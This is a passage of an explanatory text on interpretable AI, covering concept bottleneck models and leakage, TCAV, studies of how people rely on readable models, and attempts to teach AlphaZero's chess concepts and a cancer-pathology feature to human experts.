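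*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 of a mammography program, the version used in the MASAI trial, with version 2.1. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening, the figure was 44.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent before. The update therefore brought the program closer to the radiologists' verdicts without making it better at flagging interval cancers, though many of those may have been impossible to see at screening. A clinic that installs version 2.1 because of MASAI's results assumes that they also hold for a version the trial did not test.

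## Models built to decide through named human concepts

A radiologist who disagrees with a mammography program can overrule its score but can't find which sign it misread and correct that reading. Some researchers therefore build models that first describe a case in terms doctors already use and then compute a decision from the description alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this idea, which had lost ground to neural networks that predict an answer directly from an image.

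In these models, a concept is a predicate that people have named in advance, such as "has a bone spur". The concepts form a bottleneck because information about the picture should reach the decision only through them. If this works as intended, a doctor and a model can reach the same verdict for the same reasons.

### From an X-ray to a grade

Koh and colleagues' main example is osteoarthritis of the knee, which radiologists grade by signs on an X-ray, such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. The team had 36,369 X-rays, whose severity grades it regrouped into four levels from 0 to 3. It also had radiologists' ratings of ten concepts, covering spurs, narrowing and hardened bone in different parts of the knee.

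The model consists of two functions:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g turns the X-ray x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and f computes the grade ŷ from those scores alone.

Suppose a simplified model rates three concepts from 0 to 3 and computes

grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.3 × spurs + 0.1 × hardening

For one knee, g gives 2 for narrowing, 3 for spurs and 1 for hardening. The result is 2.2, so the model reports grade 2. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the spur score to 0. The result falls to 1.3, and the model reports grade 1. This drop doesn't predict what would happen if a surgeon removed a real spur, because a spur can indicate severe arthritis without causing it.

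Developers can train the two functions in three ways. In separate training, g learns to reproduce the radiologists' concept ratings, while f learns to compute grades from those same ratings. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, including the wrong ones. In joint training, both functions learn together by minimising a combined penalty, summed over all training cases:

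L(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here L penalises a wrong grade, Lⱼ penalises a wrong score for concept j, and λ sets how much weight the concept penalties get. If λ is close to zero, the developers get an ordinary network in which ten of the numbers have medical names but were barely trained to match them.

Koh and colleagues also trained models to identify 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

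| Training | Knees: typical error in the grade (root mean square) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

In 2020 these results counted against a common belief that models that predict through concepts must be less accurate. On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It also led to fewer errors when the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. An ordinary network that had learned to associate each species with a type of scenery misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, compared with 48 per cent for a jointly trained bottleneck.

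Replacing the model's scores for just two knee concepts with the radiologists' ratings also helped, reducing the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers simulated these corrections with ratings they already had, and they acknowledge that only studies with real users could show how well a doctor and the model would do together. Separately trained models did best once all ten concepts were correct, because their f had been trained on correct ratings. But in a jointly trained model with λ at only 0.01, true concept values made the grades slightly worse, so its "bone spur" score evidently reflected something besides bone spurs.

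### Why the name is not enough

The concept labels can cause some of the mismatch between a concept's name and its score. Most of the knee ratings existed only for people who had shown definite arthritis at some point, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. "No spur" could therefore mean that nobody had recorded whether there was one. The bird labels came from online workers who often disagreed, so the researchers gave every bird the majority label for its species. A crow with white feathers in its wings would still be labeled black-winged if most crows in the data were. g therefore learns something closer to "belongs to a black-winged species".

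Even with perfect labels, a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that 1,000 X-rays are too blurred for g to detect whether there is a spur, and that 600 of the knees have one. Half of the knees have severe arthritis. Spurs are equally common in the severe and mild cases, so knowing whether a knee has a spur would not help anyone grade it. The best "bone spur" score for each knee is 0.60.

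Now suppose g instead gives 0.62 to 450 of the severe knees and 50 of the mild ones, and 0.58 to the rest. A doctor would read both numbers as "probably a spur". But f can classify every knee above 0.60 as severe and the rest as mild, and get 900 of the 1,000 right.

Joint training favors this arrangement. Under the logarithmic penalty from the hospital-admissions example, the average penalty for the concept rises only from 0.6730 to 0.6738, while the penalty for the grade falls from 0.693 to 0.325. The developers would have to set λ above 440 for the arrangement to raise the total penalty.

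Correcting the concept can make the model's grades less accurate. Suppose a radiologist examines sharper images of all 1,000 knees and correctly enters 1 for each knee with a spur and 0 for each knee without one. The function f now classifies the 600 knees with spurs as severe and the other 400 as mild, and the accuracy of its grades falls from 90 to 50 per cent. The doctor and the model had applied the phrase "bone spur" to mostly the same knees, but the grades had depended on something else.

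Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found signs of leakage in the knee task. They trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a model that computed the grade from the radiologists' rating of that concept. The table shows the typical error for one of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

| Source of the concept values | One concept | All ten concepts |
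|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Separate training | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' ratings | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model using one concept predicted the grade almost as well as a model using ten, and much better than the true value of that concept could. The model's score for that concept must therefore have included other information about severity. The radiologists' ratings of all ten concepts predicted the grade far better than any model did, so the named concepts were nearly sufficient to predict the grade, but the models were poor at predicting the concepts from the X-rays.

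Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that separate training might be the only safe method. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that keeping g from learning about the final task isn't enough. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no fours or fives. A second network then classified each digit as odd or even from those two scores. The true answer to both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time. A digit's score for "is a 4" depends on how closely it resembles a 4, and this resemblance happened to differ between odd and even digits.

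Leakage gets worse when people leave out a concept that matters. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck included only two. Predicting from the true values of those two gave an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for them also carried information about the third. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in cancer care. A model that recommends treatment from a biopsy may have a concept for how aggressive the tumour looks, but none for whether the cancer has spread. If its score for the tumour's appearance also varies with spread, a doctor who corrects that score will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to appearance.

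One remedy for leakage is to round each score to "yes" or "no" before computing the decision, so that 0.62 and 0.58 both become "yes". Parisini and colleagues treat separately trained models of this kind as free of leakage by definition. But rounding also discards the difference between a spur that is barely more likely than not and one that is almost certain. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that many yes-or-no answers can together reveal a lot about a picture even if each is meaningless. Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 kinds of picture.

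### Measuring and repairing leakage

Researchers had proposed several measures of leakage by 2023. Parisini and colleagues found that one of them, the Oracle Impurity Score, was fairly high even for the rounded, separately trained models that they regard as free of leakage. Their own measure compares how much a concept's score reveals about the answer with how much its true value does:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

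H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the score or the true value reduces that uncertainty. For the blurred X-rays, H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing the true value does not reduce it, and knowing the score reduces it by 0.53 bits, so the leakage is 0.53. A second measure compares how much the concepts reveal about one another.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both identified every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with true values, one model still did as well as its concepts allowed, but the other fell 67 percentage points short.

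Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a similar measure but test it mainly on artificial data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a more concrete example, in which a score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because the name helps a model classify people as male.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to the training objective. A score can contain information beyond everything relevant to its concept, so developers also need to penalise the excess. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that one such penalty cut leakage about the answer by 30 per cent, from 0.208 to 0.145, while the concept scores became more accurate.

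A low leakage figure can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model. One had almost no leakage (0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck) because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A doctor could read every concept it displayed correctly and still learn little about how it reached its decision.

Another test, described in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is to reassign the concept labels to pictures at random and retrain the model. The labels then contain no information about the pictures, so a model that still predicts the answer well must be getting its information some other way, a problem known as leakage. The paper's own type of model showed no sign of leakage, but an older type, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

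Some researchers think leakage is worth tolerating, since experts can rarely name everything that matters. Many recent models include a path from the picture to the decision that bypasses the concepts and carries information they leave out. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), removing this path can greatly reduce accuracy. Such a model might still be useful to a doctor if correcting its concepts reliably improved its decisions.

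*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user corrects only some of a model's concepts. Earlier work had trained models to do well once a user had corrected every concept, but few users would check hundreds of them. The team corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, in bird models with 50 concepts and a side route. Even in models trained to benefit from full correction, 91.2 per cent of these sequences had a stage at which the model's average penalty was higher than with no corrections. Adding a new training penalty for corrections that make the result worse lowered this to 51.4 per cent. It also made the worst stages much less harmful, and accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent.

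A correction can make a prediction worse even without leakage, because two mistakes may have cancelled out. In the simplified knee model, the radiologist lowered the grade from 2 to 1 by removing a false spur. Suppose the model had also scored the narrowing too low, and the right score was 3. With both scores right, the result would have been 1.9, or grade 2, so the radiologist's accurate correction changed a correct grade to a wrong one.

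### Looking for a concept in a finished model

Developers of a concept bottleneck must choose the concepts before training and find labels for them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a way to look for a human concept in an ordinary network that is already trained.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes. The researcher collects some pictures of striped things, perhaps thirty, along with some random pictures, and records the activity that each produces in one layer of the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction v in that layer that best separates the striped pictures from the random ones. For each picture x of a zebra, the researcher calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the zebra score:

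S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the layer's activity, and ∇h measures how the zebra score h changes as that activity changes. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive, so it is 0.8 if the step would raise the zebra score in 80 pictures out of 100. Even an arbitrary collection of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ consistently from 0.5.

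The test showed that stripes mattered for recognising zebras, and red for recognising fire engines. It also showed that one network's "apron" output was sensitive to a direction learned from pictures of women, although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. In a network that grades eye disease in people with diabetes, the output for mild disease was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease. This may explain why the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor the researchers consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight for mild cases.

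Koh and colleagues point out that TCAV by itself can find a direction for a concept but doesn't show how to change that concept without changing anything else. They also found that such directions predicted the knee concepts less accurately than a bottleneck model did, with a typical error of 0.68 compared with 0.53.

A positive test shows that the output responds to a direction that separates the researcher's examples from random pictures, but that direction may not represent the concept the researcher had in mind. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes came first, presumably because executives often wear pinstriped suits. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that the direction for a concept can be inconsistent between layers, overlap with the directions for other concepts and depend on where in the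 picture the concept appears.

The TCAV score also doesn't measure how much a concept matters. It is the fraction of pictures in which a small step toward the concept would make the network favor the class more, so a concept with a tiny effect in nearly every picture can score 0.9. Researchers can test only for concepts they think of. If someone had suspected ink and collected some photographs of inked skin, TCAV might have shown that the melanoma network was sensitive to it.

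Heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected an output, don't require anyone to suggest a concept, but people find them hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues asked 50 people to judge from such maps whether a network had relied more on a picture or on the caption printed in it. Participants were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Margeloiu and colleagues found that maps for a bird's "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. The maps may be at fault, or the reason may be that leg colour was labelled by species, so the label can be predicted from any part of the bird that identifies its species.

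### Whether people rely better on what they can read

A model that uses its concepts exactly as people understand them still helps only if reading them leads to better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a simpler kind of readable model, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. For the ordinary apartments, all versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

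People who saw the two-fact model's formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model without its formula, although on ordinary apartments participants would, on average, have done better by copying the model.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not see it. The same happened in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

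In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, some participants saw a notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the formula again did not make them significantly worse at correcting the mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra figures had distracted people from the apartment itself.

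Yet the researchers had designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Being able to read the model helped them find its weaknesses, even though it hindered participants judging one apartment at a time. The participants were also lay people using a pricing formula, so doctors reading familiar concepts might do better.

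Clinicians seem to like explanations in their own terms. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality to be useful in 75 per cent of cases. For prostate scans, ten radiologists thought that explanations attributing the output to parts of the image were hard to understand and had no clinical use. In a different study, seven radiologists used interactive concept-based explanations, and the results were positive for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scoring. The groups were small and the studies had different designs, so the contrast is only suggestive.

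People can also like an explanation without deciding better because of it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians used a program that let them inspect the grounds for its predictions. They became significantly more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases. When the program they used displayed high confidence, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and diagnosed less accurately.

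Some studies report clearer benefits. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one, but its participants saw only cases in which the program's advice was correct, so anything that made them more willing to follow the program would have looked like an improvement. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, provides better evidence. When the participants' first answers and the program's predictions were both wrong, explanations of the predictions moved people towards the right answer. An explanation can evidently help readers recognise a bad prediction, at least when they think about it.

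Getting people to think may depend on the order of events. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often accepted even wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and review the case. This fits the apartment experiment in which people committed to a price first. A hospital could ask a radiologist to rate the spurs and the narrowing before seeing the model's ratings.

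Even that precaution would not protect the radiologist from leakage. Suppose the screen shows "bone spur: yes" and the radiologist has independently found the same spur, but the model grades the knee as severe because its bone spur score was 0.62 rather than 0.58. The radiologist has confirmed a reason that played no part in the grade, and will probably trust the grade more as a result.

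## Teaching people a model's concepts: chess grandmasters and pathologists

A concept bottleneck works only with predicates that people already have. If a network has learned a useful sign of disease that no doctor has noticed, the sign won't be on the developers' list of concepts, so a bottleneck model must either omit it or include it in the score for another concept. The alternative is to leave the network as it is and teach its concept to people. Researchers have tried this with chess grandmasters and pathologists.

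In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine how such a concept might turn up. People in a community are dying younger than they used to, and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, court rulings and traffic data, and it groups together some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of the crucial factor. If the factor is an undiscovered disease, people only need a name for it. But it may fit none of their existing categories, and then they would hardly know what kind of thing to look for. Cappelen and Dever call content alien when people can't express it in their own language.

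### Concepts nobody has learned and concepts nobody could learn

People who encounter alien content can look for something similar among their own concepts, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but confusing them would rarely cause mistakes. People can also try to acquire the content, which Cappelen and Dever call integration. The easy way is to define a new word, such as "gloobish", to mean "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". But people learn nothing from this definition that they couldn't already learn from the light, just as nobody learns Greek by defining a word to mean whatever a certain line of Homer means.

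With real integration, "gloobish" would refer to the feature itself, much as Burge's patient could talk about arthritis by relying on the doctor's use of the word. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure people can defer to a machine like this, since deference may involve respect for what somebody else knows. They suggest people might learn an unfamiliar category from examples, which is the approach both teaching experiments took.

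The philosopher Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, would not call the mysterious factor alien. Eklund compares such cases to "grue", Nelson Goodman's invented predicate for things that are either green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. Even a predicate so much stranger than "grue" that nobody could learn it in practice would still function as an ordinary predicate. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure, such as one without names or predicates, or one whose sentences describe the world without being true or false. By this standard, the property S that StopSignDetector tracks is not alien, however complicated it is. People who have to rely on a classifier will care more about whether its categories can be learned, and Eklund's distinction doesn't settle that.

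Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define alien concepts by whether people can learn them. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the processes inside it.) Let C_M be the set of concepts available to a machine and C_H the set available to a person. The concepts that the machine has and the person lacks are C_M \ C_H. Some of these will become understandable with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. Alien concepts, C_A, are the ones that won't:

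C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H

A six-year-old who has no concept of a prime number can still acquire one, so the concept is not alien to the child. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They think their field depends on some version of this conjecture, but they offer no argument for it and invite others to prove or refute it.

If people can learn a concept, it isn't alien in this sense, but it is hard to show that a concept is alien, since a failed lesson may only mean that the teaching was bad. Whether a concept counts as alien may also depend on how much help the learner gets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow unlimited time, memory aids and other tools, so a concept that a team of scientists could master in ten years would not be alien, although it would be no use to a doctor who must treat a patient now. People also differ in what they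 already know, which is one reason to start with the best chess players in the world.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many correspondences between its network's activity and human chess concepts. Other chess networks seem to depart from those concepts in their deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports detecting ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in deeper ones. This shows that familiar concepts are harder to find in the deeper layers, but not what those layers contain instead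 or whether anyone could learn it.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to extract concepts that chess players lack and teach players those concepts. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. As in TCAV, they assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, but they had no labelled examples to start from because nobody yet knew what the concepts were.

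They used AlphaZero's search. In any position, the program explores many possible continuations and ends up with one preferred line of play and several weaker ones. If a plan lies behind the preferred line, something in the network's activity should distinguish that line from the others. The researchers therefore look for a list of weights, v, such that at every step t

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

where z⁺ₜ is the activity in one layer on the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activity on a weaker line. When the plan is to avoid something, they reverse the inequality. Among the lists that satisfy these conditions they choose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which favours directions that involve few of the layer's numbers. (The gap must also exceed some margin, or a list of zeros would pass.)

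Suppose a layer contained only two numbers, (2, 7) on the preferred line and (5, 1) on a weaker one. The plan might be to raise the second number (7 against 1) or to keep the first number low (2 against 5). If the next step gives (6, 5) on the preferred line and (4, 2) on the weaker one, only raising the second number still fits. One of the layers the team searched has 16,384 numbers, so a single comparison is consistent with a huge number of directions. This is the qua problem again, and the team reduced it by comparing each preferred line with weaker lines that branch off at several points.

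Most of the directions the team found were useless for teaching because they matched ideas players already had or applied to only one position. The team narrowed the search in three ways. First, they started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. Their disagreements probably involve something AlphaZero learned late.

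They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

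Finally, they tested each concept for novelty by trying to reconstruct its direction from the main directions in which the network's activity varies. They did this once with positions from grandmasters' games and once with positions from AlphaZero's own games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test.

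The novelty test compares AlphaZero's play with recorded human games, which don't show everything players know. A grandmaster may understand a plan but avoid it because it takes too long to work out in a timed game. Schut and colleagues point out that people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be weak or short of time, whereas AlphaZero trained to play the best move. So some of the concepts that passed the test may have been missing from the recorded games even though some players already knew them.

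### Four grandmasters

The team taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player studied three or four concepts. For each concept, the player tried to solve four puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried four new ones. The players never received a name or explanation for any concept, or learned which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

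| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | +21 |

(The article prints "7/15" for the last player, but its own figure of 6 points fits 16 puzzles.)

In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero's plan is to move the bishop two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then bring it back to the square the grandmaster chose. White seems to have wasted a move, but Black's pawn has left a weakness near the king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, a sacrifice that would lose without that weakness. In another puzzle for this concept, a quiet queen move prepares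 White to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four new ones afterwards.

Every player improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weak. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but given that pattern of gains and losses, it must be at least about 0.32. Even with the larger error, the gain would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 13 concepts were independent, but all the results came from only four people. Since each player studied different concepts, nobody can tell whether player 1 learned quickly or had easier material. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

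A bigger worry is the lack of a control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, players might simply have started to look for odd, slow manoeuvres and sacrifices. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for surprising moves anyway. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters solutions from AlphaZero's games that were unrelated to the concepts in the final puzzles. They made this comparison for the student networks but describe none for the players.

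The scoring may also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. Such a player may have understood the idea but disagreed about its value in that position, and would have scored the same as someone who didn't understand it at all.

### Cancer cells next to fat

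The cancer study started from a neural network that predicts how long patients with bowel cancer will survive. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network was trained on tissue slides from 3,652 cases. The training label was death from the disease, which avoided the disputes over diagnosis that affect other cancer models. In two further sets of patients, the network's AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69.

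Facts that doctors already use, such as how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the model's scores. To find out what else mattered, the researchers used a second network to group small patches of the slides that looked alike. The mix of groups in a patient's slides explained 73 to 80 per cent of the variation. The group associated with the highest predicted risk showed clusters of abnormal cancer cells next to fat, and the researchers named it the tumour adipose feature, or TAF.

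TAF accounts for part of what the survival model does, but it may not match anything inside that model, because the groups came from the second network. The AlphaZero team, by contrast, took its directions from the activity of the network that was playing.

People quickly learned to recognise TAF. After studying 25 patches that showed it and 25 that didn't, they sorted 200 more with 87.0 to 95.5 per cent accuracy. But matching a computer's grouping of patches would help patients only if TAF still predicted survival when people looked for it on whole slides.

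In 2023 Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues tested this on 258 Italian patients with colon cancer. Two pathologists examined the slides and recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. They found it in 120 patients, and it was widespread in 63 of them. The pathologists agreed 90 per cent of the time about whether it was widespread. If they had assigned that label at random at the same rates, they would have agreed about two-thirds of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69.

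Patients with the feature died sooner. After the researchers adjusted for cancer stage, the death rate at any given time was 1.55 times as high in patients with TAF as in those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For widespread TAF, the ratio was 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85). If 30 out of 100 patients without the feature died within five years, a constant ratio of 1.87 would imply about 49 deaths among 100 similar patients with widespread TAF.

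The pathology study is better evidence of a useful concept than the chess study. The chess study marked the grandmasters' answers correct if they matched AlphaZero's, so a player who avoided one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have been marked wrong. The pathology study compared the pathologists' scores with which patients died, an outcome that neither the pathologists nor the model controlled.

### A category that pathologists had already drawn

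A group of pathologists, working independently, had already defined a feature similar to TAF, which they call SARIFA. A tumour has SARIFA if cancer cells directly touch fat cells at its advancing edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. Members of the group compared the two features in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024).

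They examined 175 patches the computer had assigned to TAF, and 117 of them (66.9 per cent) also met the definition of SARIFA. All of the 25 most typical patches met it, and none of the 125 patches the computer had left out of TAF did. The two categories mostly differed where a thin layer of other tissue or mucus separated the cancer from the fat. In a few patches, the computer seems to have grouped inflamed tissue or clusters of nerve cells with cancer because they look similar.

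The difference may matter to patients. Among 138 tumours without SARIFA, 45 showed TAF, and the patients with TAF did not do significantly worse than the others. Reitsam and colleagues think this may mean that direct contact with fat is what makes these tumours dangerous, in which case the computer's category is a little too broad. But a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect, and the reviewers had helped to develop SARIFA.

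If they are right, pathologists who learned TAF from the computer's patches and then required direct contact would be correcting the model's concept, just as the model had added to theirs. They would also have to decide whether "TAF" means whatever the computer puts in the group or the contact that makes these cancers deadly. A tumour behind a thin layer of scar tissue can have TAF in the first sense, but in the second sense the computer misclassified it.

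The overlap also makes it doubtful that TAF was ever in C_M \ C_H. Pathologists had the concepts of tumour, fat and adjacency, and some had combined them in nearly the same way. Most of the others learned that this familiar sight is related to survival. A model can therefore teach people a useful predicate without having any concept that they lack.

Later research supports the link between fat and bowel cancer. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* covers more than 4,000 patients from four cohorts and finds that tumours in direct contact with fat are more common among patients whom a model ranks as high risk. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (Krogue and colleagues, 2023) describes machine-learned features associated with spread to the lymph nodes. One of them resembles TAF, although only 11 of the 35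 sample patches that Reitsam and colleagues checked met their definition of SARIFA. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a review of the evidence, concludes that contact with fat predicts worse outcomes, but every study it includes used past cases. None of these studies shows that patients live longer when pathologists report the feature.

### Recognising a concept, naming it and knowing why it matters

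The pathologists can recognise new instances of what they learned. It is less clear that the grandmasters can, because they were asked only to find a move. A strong player might do that by calculating well in each position, without noticing that four puzzles had anything in common. A direct test would mix new positions from two concepts and ask the players to sort them.

TAF also has a name and a short description, so one pathologist can explain it to another over the telephone. The chess concepts have neither, though Schut and colleagues describe the one with the wandering bishop as exploiting tactical weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims. They also found that it is connected to familiar ideas such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. But they concede that their description may miss part of it and that it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common. Some researchers propose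 coining new words for such concepts, and have tried this with language models. Players would still have to learn from examples when to use a new word.

Chess players are better placed than pathologists to understand why a concept matters. A grandmaster who plays through AlphaZero's line can see, without trusting AlphaZero, that the pawn move exposes the king and that the sacrifice fails without that move. Pathologists have only hypotheses about why TAF matters. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that the fat may be a sign of obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, that fat cells may help the cancer along, or that the pattern may simply accompany tumours with ragged, invasive edges. Reitsam and colleagues favour a direct interaction between cancer and fat, partly because two genes involved in handling fatty acids seem to be more active in cancers with a poor outlook.

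So people can apply a concept without knowing what it is or why it works. Whether that is enough depends on what they need it for. Suppose a model rates a patient called Elena as high risk, and a pathologist finds widespread TAF on her slides. The pathologist now has a reason for concern that doesn't depend on the model, because L'Imperio's team measured how patients fare when people see this feature. Elena can also ask for a second opinion on the finding. None of this requires anyone to know why the feature is dangerous, but it wouldn't be possible if the hospital had only the score.

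But the pathologist has not yet explained the model's decision. TAF is associated with high scores across many patients, but that doesn't show that it raised Elena's score. The model may have responded mainly to something else on her slides, as the knee model did when it graded a joint as severe because of information hidden in the score for a bone spur. To find out, researchers would have to change or remove the relevant patches and see whether her score fell.

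Knowing why a feature predicts outcomes also helps people see when it will stop predicting them. Suppose doctors begin treating bowel cancer with a drug that keeps tumours from taking up fat. In patients who take the drug, TAF should become much less alarming if fat cells feed the cancer, but remain as bad a sign if the pattern only accompanies ragged tumours. Two pathologists who agree about every slide could still disagree about what to tell Elena once she is on the drug, and the examples that taught them to recognise TAF would not help them decide.

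## Language models: shared words and possibly different concepts

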